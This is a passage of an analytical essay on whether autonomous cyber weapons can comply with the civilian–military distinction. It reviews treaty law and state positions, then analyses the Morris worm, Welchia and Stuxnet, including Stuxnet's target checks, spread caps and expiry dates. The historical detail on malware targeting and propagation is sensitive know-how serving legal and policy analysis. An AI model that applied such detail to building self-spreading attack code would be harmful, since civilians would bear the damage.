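# Can autonomous cyber agents be built to respect the civilian–military distinction?

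## What the law asks and what attack software can check

Distinction is the rule in the law of war that armed forces may attack combatants and military objectives but never civilians or civilian objects. Its drafters had soldiers, artillery and aircraft in mind. States now also attack through computer networks, and some of the software they use runs without a person controlling it in real time. Such a program reaches a machine, examines it, and then either does damage or leaves the machine alone. Whether it can respect distinction depends on what the rule requires of an attacker and what the program can find out about the machine it has reached.

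### The rules

The main written source of the civilian–military distinction is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Any other object is civilian. The wording about circumstances matters a good deal for software because an object's status can change while the object itself stays the same. If an army unit sets up its radio room in a school gymnasium,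 the gymnasium can become a military objective that afternoon and stop being one when the unit leaves.

Article 50 of the Protocol also requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, attackers who are unsure whether the enemy is using a house, a school or some other object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" for military action must presume that it is not. This second presumption covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and a rack of rented servers, unlike a school, may have no obvious normal purpose.

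An attack on a military objective must also be proportionate. The Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, considers this perhaps the hardest rule to apply. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, Schmitt (2022) points out that it requires comparing two values that have no common measure.

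Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Software that copies itself risks violating this ban. Schmitt's example is destructive malware placed in a military system linked to a civilian network, where it is likely to spread uncontrollably. But he doubts that much malware is unlawful in itself, since an attacker could release even a randomly spreading program inside a closed military network. In his view, illegality usually depends on where and how people use the malware.

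Article 57 sets out precautions for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, and warn the population unless circumstances prevent it. These duties fall on people, and a program can at most carry out the checks that its makers and users have chosen for it.

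Schmitt thinks the duty to call off an attack will be mostly meaningless in cyberspace, because the effect follows launch almost at once. This is convincing for a single command sent to a single server, but less so for a program that copies itself from machine to machine for weeks. The attacker then has plenty of time to learn that something has gone wrong, but can act on it only if the builders included a way to stop the program.

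Not every state has joined the treaty. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Their absence matters less than it might because the main rules (distinction, proportionality and precaution) also bind states as customary law, according to Biggio and Kastelic (2026) in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a legal reference work from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says some states outside the treaty also accept its definition of a military objective as customary.

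These rules apply only during armed conflict. Much of the best-known malware appeared in peacetime or came from criminals, so the rules did not govern its release. We can still use them to judge whether software built that way could have complied.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Proportionality and most of the precautions apply to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A bombing clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear that code that switches off a bank does. States have discussed the question at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on an answer.

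Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, orders the possible answers from narrowest to widest in *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), a post for the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute on the law of war. The table follows the same order. Most of the state names come from CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, and the right-hand column shows what each answer leaves uncovered.

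| Step | A cyber operation is an attack if | Support | Harm outside the attack rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never: code does not in itself involve violence | Nobody in public | All of it |
| 1 | The attacker can reasonably expect death, injury or physical damage | Denmark, Israel, Peru | Shutdowns and deleted data with no physical result |
| 2 | It breaks a system so badly that someone must replace physical parts | Most Tallinn Manual experts; Ukraine's defence ministry | Shutdowns that technicians can repair by reinstalling software |
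| 3 | It disables the system, with or without physical damage | France, Germany, Japan, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Altered or deleted records on a system that keeps running |
| 4 | It corrupts or destroys data, even if the system keeps running | Several states that regard data as an object | Spying and other operations that leave data intact |

Even under the physical-damage view, an operation's foreseeable consequences count, not just the code's immediate effect. Schmitt mentions an operation against a power grid during a winter storm, which could kill people by cutting off their heating. Israel also counts such consequences, and Biggio and Kastelic cite its example of an attacker who shuts off a military airfield's electricity, expecting an aircraft to crash as a result.

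For a wiper, malware that destroys data, the choice of step can decide whether an operation counts as an attack. Suppose a wiper leaves a civilian ministry's computers unable to start, but their components still work and technicians can restore them by reinstalling the software. A state that requires physical damage or replaced parts would not consider this an attack. France would, because it considers an operation an attack when equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily, if the victim has to act to restore it. If the wiper instead deleted pension records from a server that kept running normally, only the widest reading would count the operation as an attack.

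Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has tried to set a threshold in an internal Green Paper, which Colonel Inna Zavorotko, head of the ministry's international law division, describes in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). The Green Paper extends "attack" to a loss of function serious enough to require new physical components. Zavorotko presents this as a middle position, though by Liivoja's account it is close to what most of the Tallinn experts already thought. The test case is the December 2023 operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which cut off roughly 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and air-raid alert relays. Zavorotko concludes that it can plausibly count as an attack. That conclusion may well be right, but the harms listed are lost service and lost money, and the Green Paper's standard depends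 on whether anyone had to replace hardware.

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned "attack" in their published positions. Twelve took a broad view of the term, six took a narrow one, and six had not committed themselves. These counts are rough because a state's position can be classified in more than one way. New Zealand, for example, counts loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and treat it as a narrow reading, while CCDCOE lists New Zealand on the broad side.

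A related dispute is whether data is an "object". If it is, civilian data is a civilian object and an attacker may not target it. Only eleven states had addressed the question when Biggio and Kastelic counted. Seven treated data as an object, two did not, and two wanted more study. The argument against is that lawyers have always understood objects to be visible and tangible. Schmitt presents the argument in favour by asking why the law would protect a paper archive but not an electronic version of the same files. He also warns that treating all data as an object would rule out much psychological warfare by cyber means, although states have long regarded psychological warfare as a normal part of war. France protects content such as records as an object, but for the data that makes systems run, it considers the effect on the equipment.

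Biggio and Kastelic hold that a military operation short of an attack must still aim only at military objectives, with constant care for civilians, but that proportionality and the more detailed precautions no longer apply. Schmitt describes a looser practice open to states that define "attack" narrowly. They could block a civilian broadcaster's website by flooding it with traffic, and the ban on attacking civilian objects would not apply because blocking would not count as an attack. Three ICRC lawyers whom he quotes read Article 48 more strictly, as forbidding operations meant solely to disrupt civilians' internet access. Schmitt doubts that states will accept this reading soon. The ICRC itself still lists civilian data and disruption without physical damage among the questions that need clarification.

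Builders of attack software therefore have no single legal specification to work from. Two states could test the same program and agree on everything it does, but disagree about whether proportionality applies to it.

### The parts of a self-directing tool

A self-directing tool is attack software that carries out its task without a person controlling it in real time. Legal writers usually speak of "autonomous cyber capabilities", meaning software agents that perform set tasks through cyberspace with no human control or oversight while they run. Neither definition requires AI, so a program that works through a short list of conditions written years earlier is autonomous as long as nobody controls it while it runs.

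Such a tool has up to three parts. The entry part gains access to a machine. The spread part copies the tool to other machines, and a program that spreads itself this way is called a worm. The payload causes the effect the builders intended, such as deleting files or making machinery malfunction.

It helps to separate infection from execution of the payload because a tool can limit one without limiting the other. A worm might copy itself onto a hundred thousand civilian laptops and run its payload on none of them. The owners would still have to find and remove it, and the copying could slow their networks. But if the laptops go on working, few states would call the infection an attack. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) for the same reason lists unintended infection and unintended execution of the payload as separate harms, with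 separate controls for each.

Their survey of malware since 1982 shows that such controls have existed for a long time. Some are spread limits, which restrict where, how often or how long a tool copies itself. The Melissa virus of 1999, for example, sent itself to only fifty entries in a victim's address book. Others are target tests, which check a machine's features to decide whether the payload runs. Such tests kept Stuxnet inert on most of the computers it infected. A third kind, the kill switch, is a condition or signal that makes a tool stop after release. Flame, which Kaspersky Lab identified in 2012, had a kill switch that let its controllers send a module to delete the program from an infected machine.

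This record is weak evidence of humanitarian concern, because a program that spreads slowly and breaks nothing by accident also takes longer to find. Raymond and colleagues mention avoiding detection alongside avoiding damage. The motive may make little difference to the victim, but it matters for predicting what the builders will do when staying hidden no longer helps them.

### Two conditions and a shared machine

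People can use a cyber weapon discriminately only if they can direct it against targets they have explicitly designated and it keeps significant harm to everything else to a minimum. A weapon can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

For example, suppose an attacker wants to disable a machine called I and can reach it only through two others, J and K. A well-designed tool can pass through J and K and leave them as it found them. But two more systems, A and B, need I in order to work. A is military and is the attacker's real target, while B is civilian. Even if the tool confirms that it has reached I and directly damages nothing else, disabling I makes B fail along with A.

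Whether the attacker may lawfully strike I then depends on proportionality, which weighs the harm to B against the military advantage of stopping A. The attacker cannot judge this by inspecting I, because it has to know that B exists, that B depends on I, and what people use B for. For example, an attacker may correctly identify a foreign ministry's mail server and never learn that the health ministry runs its mail through the same machine. Watching for side effects during the operation does not solve this, because the attacker cannot monitor a connection it does not know about.

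Milder damage to I can also be worse for B. If I goes offline, B's engineers may have planned for a lost connection, so that B shuts down safely or switches to a backup. If I stays up but sends late or corrupted data, B may keep running and act on that data.

Biggio and Kastelic describe a scenario with much the same structure. A wiper hits the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One runs military simulations, and the other runs civilian applications and holds social security data. The attacker expects electrical failures and fires in both buildings, so this is an attack under any of the published views. The views differ on what the attacker must weigh. If data is an object, the social security records count as civilian property in their own right; if it is not, the attacker must count the damage to the building and the machines but not the loss of the records themselves.

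The same difficulty arises in the ordinary A-and-B case. The treaty's proportionality rule counts civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. If B merely stops working for a week and nobody is hurt, a state with a narrow idea of damage may find no civilian harm to count. Schmitt makes this point about submarine cables, which carry over 95 per cent of international data and serve both military and civilian users. The prevailing view is that any military use, however slight, makes an object a military objective, or at least the parts of it that an attacker cannot easily separate. Cutting a cable could disrupt civilian life across a country, but proportionality as states now understand it would probably not prohibit the attack.

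Schmitt suggests requiring some minimum level of military use before an object loses its protection, or a policy of sparing essential civilian services. Either would help B, but the attacker would also need to know how much people use a system and for what, which is the kind of information a program on I is least likely to find there.

### Passive, active and hybrid control

Raymond and colleagues sort the ways of applying a tool's limits by where the decision happens. Under passive control, the software observes its surroundings and acts on logic already in its code. Under active control, an outside decision-maker directs the software by sending commands or updating its code. Hybrid control combines the two. For example, the software might first check a machine's configuration and, if it matches, contact a control server.

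Their sorting is imperfect, since they class a counter that caps automatic copying as active control, even though a program that counts its own copies is following its internal logic and nobody outside is deciding anything. The division is still useful because it shows what an attacker gives up by letting a tool run alone. Under active control, a person may notice something odd and stop the tool. But active control needs a working connection, and a well-guarded military network may have no link to the internet. A tool meant for such a network has to rely on passive control, so its builders must make every decision in advance.

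That can be enough in a narrow set of cases. The best candidate is a fixed military target that people have already verified, that is easy to recognise from technical data, has no link to civilian systems and sits in surroundings that hardly change. Few networks meet these conditions. The argument for keeping a person involved is strong where systems are shared or conditions change, but Schmitt expects speed to make this impractical and writes that those who insist on a human in or on the loop "are waging a losing battle". His prediction is about what armed forces will find practical and gives no reason to think that the software will judge well.

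AI complicates the idea of passive control. In 2013, logic resident in the code meant conditions that a programmer had written down and a reviewer could read. An AI agent, which uses a language model to plan and take actions on computers toward a given goal, also acts without outside direction, but there is no complete list of the conditions it acts on. Unlike code that follows a fixed list, it can adapt when the network differs from what its users expected. It is also harder to predict, so it is harder to establish before release that its effects will stay within limits.

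Raymond and colleagues caution that, under any of these arrangements, control over malware "is only as good as the intelligence informing its development". A target test compares a machine with a description. If the description is wrong, or fits more machines than its developers realised, the test will work as written and the payload will run in the wrong place. Raymond and colleagues also note that very specific checks can reveal the intended victim to anyone who captures the tool early, and may give clues to who built it, so an attacker who values secrecy has some reason to make the checks less precise or to conceal them.

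### Technical features and military status

Raymond and colleagues list many features that software can check, including the operating system and its version, the language settings, the date, the network address, the user names, the attached hardware and sometimes its serial numbers. None of these is a legal category. Attackers use each as a proxy for something they believe about the machine, and some are poor proxies. For example, the first version of Conficker, a worm from 2008, did not infect computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. A keyboard layout is decent evidence of the language someone types in, but it is weak evidence of where they are and doesn't show whether they are a soldier or a nurse.

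A serial number is much better because it can single out one device, but matching it confirms only the device's identity. People concluded earlier that the device was a military objective, based on intelligence about who used it and for what, and the code relies on that conclusion no matter how much later the payload runs. A machine-readable emblem for medical systems, now in development, would let software read one kind of legal status directly, but most civilian systems would not be entitled to carry it.

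Some of the facts that determine military status cannot be found on the machine. Most states would consider a computer that handles a country's oil exports civilian. But Schmitt explains that the United States is among the few that count objects which merely sustain a war effort as military objectives, so the same computer with the same settings can be a lawful target for one attacker and a protected object for another. Whether an attack offers the definite military advantage that the Protocol requires also depends on the state of the war that day. A program may confirm with certainty that it has reached the server its makers described, yet have no way to learn that the army moved out last month and a hospital moved in.

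## The Morris worm and Welchia: early limits that failed

Software can hardly establish whether a machine serves an army, but it should be able to check whether the machine already holds a copy of the same program. The Morris worm, the first major internet worm, included such a check to keep copies from piling up. Fifteen years later, Welchia had an apparently helpful task and an expiry date. Both worms caused serious disruption, though neither carried a destructive payload.

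### One copy per machine

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so it had to use little computing time and leave only one copy on each machine. Extra copies would make it easier to notice and could eventually crash the computer.

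Morris realized that if the worm avoided every machine that reported having a copy, administrators could protect their machines by making them report one falsely. He therefore programmed the worm to ignore the report one time in seven.

The court says the worm copied itself anyway at every seventh "yes". Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist, describes a slightly different mechanism in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), his analysis of the reconstructed code. A new copy established itself and then looked for others on the same machine. When two copies found each other, a random draw decided which would quit. But one new copy in seven skipped the check and never took part in these draws, and Spafford calls these copies "immortal". His version is probably more accurate because he worked from the code, and the court had no need to settle the detail. He also guessed the reason for the exception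 more than two years before the court set it out.

### What one in seven adds up to

A hypothetical example shows why the exception mattered so much. Suppose the check works perfectly on the copies that use it, so only one of them survives no matter how many arrive. After seven arrivals, the machine holds about two copies, the survivor and one immortal copy. After 70, it holds about 11, and after 210, about 31. The check still removes most arriving copies, but the total keeps rising as long as more arrive.

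A figure of 210 is plausible. The chronology in Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) records that a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. Not every attempt succeeds, but these came from just one university.

Arrivals also speed up, because every copy sends out more. Suppose each machine in a group starts with one immortal copy, and each immortal copy plants seven new copies on neighbouring machines every hour. On average one of those seven is immortal too, so the number of immortal copies doubles hourly and reaches 64 per machine after six hours. If the exception were one in seventy, the number would grow by a tenth each hour and take about 44 hours to reach 64. A rarer exception delays the build-up, but the length of the delay depends on how often copies try each machine, which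 Morris underestimated, according to the Second Circuit. He had also counted on copies disappearing when someone shut a computer down, but that typically happened only every week or two, far too seldom to help at anything like these rates.

The real program had further faults. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from MIT, found that the check often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other or when the machine was slow. Copies whose check failed could run indefinitely, so overload led to more permanent copies, which added to the overload. Even a copy that lost the draw spent considerable effort guessing passwords before it quit. Spafford considers the one-in-seven exception the likely main cause of the overload, though these faults must have made it worse.

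The effects appeared within hours. A common measure of load is the number of programs waiting for the processor. On a machine linking a campus to the internet, that number was normally below ten at night. At the University of Utah it reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed when its load reached 68. At Purdue, Spafford could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

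### Testing and stopping

Spafford first concluded that Morris had apparently not tested the code, or had released it too early. Federal officials later told him that Cornell's records showed early versions running on campus machines. Both can be true if the trials were small, because on a few computers with a few attempts each, the exception would have left only an occasional extra copy and looked harmless. Raymond and colleagues also blame incomplete testing, along with a poor understanding of how fast the worm would spread. But a full-scale trial would have been hard to arrange, since the conditions that broke the limit existed only on the internet. Anyone who builds a self-spreading tool has this problem, and a laboratory network solves it only to the extent that it resembles the real one.

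It is less certain that Morris cared about the limit for the victims' sake. In 1988 Spafford reasoned that someone indifferent to overload would not have included mechanisms to restrain the worm's growth. By 1991 he allowed that Morris might have meant to clog the internet. The court accepted that Morris had miscalculated, but this did not help him, because the computer crime statute required prosecutors to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, not the loss it caused.

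Morris soon noticed that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected. The code had no way to halt it, so he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The message took well over 24 hours to get through because the worm had overloaded the machines and networks carrying it. Some administrators also shut off their mail systems, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake because the mail also carried the fixes. A military attacker in Morris's position could have done little to fulfil the duty to call off an attack.

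### Counting the victims

The usual figure for the number of computers infected by the worm is 6,000. GAO (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. No organisation was responsible for counting, and GAO found no official estimate.

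Spafford's own figures also changed. In 1991 he wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 per cent of machines, which would be under 3,000. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, his 2003 retrospective, gives 3,000 to 6,000, based on "some estimates". The lower range seems better founded, since it rests on asking people at many sites, but a survey over a network that had just failed could easily miss victims. The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher's estimates ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

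According to GAO, the Morris worm did not destroy or alter any files, and the losses were in computer time and staff time. Universities, military sites and medical research facilities all had such losses. Whether a site was affected depended largely on its equipment, because the worm ran on only two families of computer. Ohio State University was unaffected because its known machines were of other types.

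The internet of 1988 had a boundary between military and civilian users. The Defense Department had moved its operational traffic onto a separate unclassified network, Milnet, while researchers used Arpanet and other networks. Eichin and Rochlis note that the worm did not differentiate between the two, and it reached sites on both, though not classified or operational military systems. People at the Defense Communications Agency separated the networks by cutting the mail links between them for almost a day. Even if the worm's one-copy limit had worked, it would not have made the worm respect the military–civilian distinction, because it restricted how many copies ran on a machine, not whose machines the worm could infect.

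### A worm that installed repairs

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. Welchia, also called Nachi, followed on 18 August and used the same flaw. According to the UC Davis notice *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, Welchia looked for unpatched Windows 2000 and XP machines, tried to remove Blaster and then applied Microsoft's patch. It would reportedly delete itself when the date reached 1 January 2004.

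This behaviour suggests that the author meant to help, but Welchia also restarted people's computers without warning and left a file-transfer server running on them. Most of the disruption came from its search for new machines. Before trying to infect an address, it sent a ping, a short message used to check whether a computer is there. Ingevaldson (2003), an engineering manager at a security company, suggested that the flood of traffic might be due to Welchia running 300 searches at once, while Blaster ran one. A ping does no harm to the machine that receives it, but thousands of infected computers sending pings continuously can overload a network, and patching a computer does not stop pings from reaching it.

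Universities noticed the problem first. In *Urgent*, a message to a university security mailing list, Pearson (2003) passed on reports of serious network degradation at several institutions, some of which had temporarily blocked all pings. Rowe (2003) wrote that the storm had "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University, although a power outage was also causing trouble there.

Ping traffic also rose steeply on Abilene, a network connecting American research universities. REN-ISAC's *Welchia/Nachi and ICMP on Abilene* (2003), a bulletin from the security centre that Pearson ran, reported incoming ping traffic approaching 500,000 packets a second three days after Welchia appeared. Pearson had cautioned the day before that nothing tied the increase directly to the worm and that other causes might have contributed. Welchia was still probably the main cause, given the timing and the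 type of traffic.

### Which worm hit whom

Accounts of the damage often confuse the two worms because they appeared a week apart and used the same flaw. The damage most firmly attributed to Welchia was to the Navy–Marine Corps Intranet, the unclassified network of two American armed services. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) names Welchia, quotes a Navy official responsible for the network, and reports that web services on 50,000 PCs almost stopped. The size of the disruption is less clear. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. A message quoted in Weeks's *Navy Marine Corps Internet hit* (2003) describes a network of 100,000 users too congested for useful work. Three-quarters of 100,000 is 75,000, not 50,000, so either the reports measured different things or some of the numbers are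 wrong.

Welchia is better supported than Blaster as the cause of the trouble with Air Canada's check-in, though the evidence is second-hand and some later accounts blame Blaster. A news digest on OODA Loop, written the day after the disruption, says that Welchia got into the airline's network. The digest describes Blaster separately as the previous week's worm, so its writer had not mixed up the names. Smarter MSP, a vendor's blog, also says Welchia forced the airline to check in passengers by hand. The claim that Welchia disrupted visa processing at the US State Department is weaker, since it comes from the same blog, which calls the worm "Welkin".

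### Harm from spreading alone

Welchia's expiry date could not have prevented any of this, because the worst reports came within four days of its release and the date was four and a half months away. A time limit caps how long a worm can cause harm, but Welchia did its damage through the amount of traffic it sent while active. Stuxnet's builders later used an expiry date too, so the difference between limiting how long a worm runs and limiting how much traffic it sends matters beyond this case.

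Weaver thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Route Fifty drew another lesson, that organisations should patch quickly. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it when Welchia got in, and a Navy captain told the outlet that caution usually rewards you but "sometimes it penalizes you". Quicker patching would have kept the worm off the Navy's machines. But the Navy was testing the patch because patches can break other software, and Welchia installed the same patch on strangers' computers without any such testing. Weaver has the better argument, because Welchia would have caused the same flood of traffic even if its repairs had been flawless.

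The two worms also show how spreading alone could bring a wartime operation under the rules on attacks. Neither worm caused physical damage, so a state that requires such damage would not consider either one an attack. France's reading, which counts lost service, would cover the computers that Morris's worm crashed and probably also a campus network that carried no traffic until technicians intervened. A network that only slowed down is a harder case, and a planner could not easily have predicted whether a given university's network would stop or just slow down.

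## Stuxnet: a narrow payload and a wide spread

Welchia had an expiry date but could infect any unpatched machine it found. Stuxnet also had an expiry date, as well as a target test so strict that Raymond and colleagues rank the worm among the most tightly controlled malware ever discovered. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, in about 2009 and 2010. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. Nobody has shown that its payload damaged anything outside Natanz, but the worm infected about 100,000 computers, the great majority of them unconnected to the plant.

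### What the payload looked for

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas fast enough to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. An enrichment plant links many centrifuges into groups called cascades. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the equipment. Engineers program them from Windows computers that often have no internet connection. Frequency converters set the speed of each motor by changing the frequency of the current it receives.

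*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the Symantec analysts Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, describes how Stuxnet identified its target. The worm could infect most Windows PCs of its day but did nothing destructive to them. If a PC had the Siemens software for programming controllers, Stuxnet examined the controllers connected to it. It looked for a Siemens S7-315-2 with a particular communications module, linked to at least 33 frequency converters made by the Finnish company Vacon or the Tehran company Fararo Paya. None of these conditions concerned the country, the language settings or the owner.

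Controllers that passed Stuxnet's checks received the payload, which first recorded the frequency at which the motors were running. After about 13 days of readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz, it raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz and raised it again to 1,064 hertz, and then the cycle restarted. During the sabotage, the operators' screens showed readings recorded during normal operation.

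Each of these conditions alone is weak evidence of a nuclear plant. Water systems, ventilation and gas pipelines all use frequency converters, and Vacon's products alone could satisfy the test, so the equipment did not have to be Iranian. The speed is much more distinctive, because ordinary pumps and fans run at or near the 50 hertz of Iran's mains electricity. Dozens of motors running together for weeks at around twenty times that frequency are probably centrifuges.

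Outsiders took some time to identify the target. Schneier, in *Stuxnet* (2010), complained that the press had settled on the Bushehr nuclear power station with almost no evidence, and he guessed that the real target would never be known. Iran did confirm that personal computers at Bushehr were infected. But *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* notes that plutonium from that type of reactor is poorly suited to weapons, which is a good reason to doubt that Bushehr was the target.

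The firmest link to Natanz comes from *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), an analysis of an older version of the worm. This version read the labels engineers had given each device and looked for module names between A21 and A28. Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The worm was also written for up to 18 cascades, each with 164 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages of set sizes, from two centrifuges in the first stage to 24 in the tenth and four in the last. The 15 stages match what outsiders know of Natanz, and it is hard to believe that another plant would share both the labels and the layout by coincidence.

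However, the target test had a gap. The 2010 versions also carried an unfinished second payload for a different Siemens controller, the S7-417. Raymond and colleagues write that Stuxnet would infect such a controller only if it was attached to six groups of 164 frequency converters. According to Symantec's more detailed account, though, the worm copied parts of the second payload onto any S7-417 that an engineer updated, without first checking for the expected equipment. The payload could not run because a piece of its code was missing. But if the controller already held a data block with a certain number, Stuxnet would overwrite three values in it, which could have disrupted whatever the controller was running. Nobody has reported such an accident, though ordinary factories using this model were protected partly because the payload was unfinished.

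### The limits on copying

Separate limits controlled how the worm spread. According to Symantec, Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB drive once that drive had infected three computers. An infected computer stopped passing the worm to new drives 21 days after it was infected. No copy would install itself after 24 June 2012. Stuxnet also spread through local networks but did not search the internet for victims, which is probably why it caused no flood of traffic like Welchia's.

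Raymond and colleagues call the cap of three and the 21-day limit "non-functional". They cite Symantec's dossier elsewhere, but their only source for this claim is Schneier's essay. He writes that Stuxnet was supposed to obey both limits "but it doesn't do that", and asks whether the cause was a programming mistake or a feature nobody had switched on. He gives no evidence, and he wrote four months before the version of the dossier they cite.

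Symantec's analysts studied the code and describe both limits as operating. Infections in their data tended to follow single lines, with one computer infecting just one other. They attribute this partly to the cap, but think the small number of samples they had recovered explains more of it. The worm could be set to infect drives without checking the date, but that option was off by default. Their analysis is much better evidence than Schneier's remark, so the limits probably worked.

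The 21-day limit may have caused the misunderstanding. Schneier, like Raymond and colleagues, takes it to mean that the worm should have erased itself after three weeks. Hot Air's *Stuxnet and the shadow war against Iran's nuclear program* (2010), a repost that relies on Chien, describes a narrower limit, under which a USB drive could carry the worm for no more than 21 days. According to the dossier, the limit stops an infected computer from infecting more drives but leaves the worm on the computer. Anyone who expected the worm to erase itself would have found it still there on day 22 and concluded that the limit had failed.

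Limits of this kind can work as designed and still allow a wide spread. Suppose every infected computer passes the worm to just one new drive within its 21 days, and every drive infects its permitted three computers. One infected computer leads to three more, then nine, then 27. After ten rounds the total is over 88,000, and no drive has exceeded its cap. The builders had limited how many computers each drive could infect but not how many drives could carry the worm, which also copied itself over local networks. The end date could not help much either, because it was still two years away when the worm was discovered.

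### 100,000 computers

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. Roughly 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran. The real total was probably higher, since a computer without an internet connection could not contact the servers. Iran's share may also be too low, since new infections there stopped appearing in the data on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the connections.

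Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, the analysts reconstructed about 12,000 infections and traced them all to ten first infections, which occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* extends this finding to all 100,000 infected computers, which goes beyond the data because nobody recovered the histories of the other 88,000 or so. Those infections may well have had the same origins, but there could have been other first infections.

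The 12,000 infections covered computers in 1,800 network domains. Symantec attributes this spread to the five organisations' work with partners. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis that describes contractors as unwitting carriers of the worm and points out that almost every large industrial or military site depends on them. This helps explain why the attackers found it hard to reach the plant without reaching others, since a contractor who carries the worm into Natanz one week may carry it into a cement works the next.

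For most owners, the harm was the time it took to find and remove the worm. Symantec calls this "noticeable collateral damage" but does not estimate it in money. Siemens had reported 14 infected control systems by October 2010, many of them in Germany, and Schneier knew of no physical damage then. He also mentions a rumour that Stuxnet had caused an Indian satellite to fail, but gives no evidence for it. The attackers also harmed two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, by stealing the digital certificates the companies used to sign their software, which Verisign then had to revoke.

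Infected computers were also at risk of further attack, because Stuxnet contacted control servers over the internet that let the attackers run any program on them. As far as anyone knows, this risk never materialised, and Symantec saw no sign that the attackers sent additional programs. But until others redirected the servers' addresses, tens of thousands of people with no part in the dispute, most of them unaware of the risk, had to rely on the attackers' self-restraint.

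The spread probably helped expose the operation, since more copies meant more chances for someone to notice one. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010, five weeks after the last of the ten known initial infections. Verisign revoked the stolen certificates in July, and Microsoft began patching the flaws in August. Symantec thinks the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by then, in which case discovery mainly kept them from continuing.

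### Why the later versions spread further

Stuxnet 0.5, the older version, is the best evidence that the builders had a narrower option. Its control servers date from 2005, and someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007.

| | Stuxnet 0.5 | Versions from 2009 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Siemens S7-417 | Siemens S7-315-2, plus the unfinished payload for the S7-417 |
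| Further checks | Device labels, layout of the cascades, weeks of steady running | At least 33 frequency converters of two makes, about 13 days at the expected speed |
| Sabotage | Closing valves on the centrifuges | Changing the speed of the motors |
| Means of spreading | Siemens project files | Siemens project files, USB drives and several routes through local networks |
| Date when spreading stops | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 |

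Version 0.5 spread inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Those files could travel on a USB drive or by email, but people who did not work with such controllers had little reason to open one. This kept the worm largely within one profession, though not within one country. Unlike a cap on copies, this limit influenced who received the worm as well as how many did.

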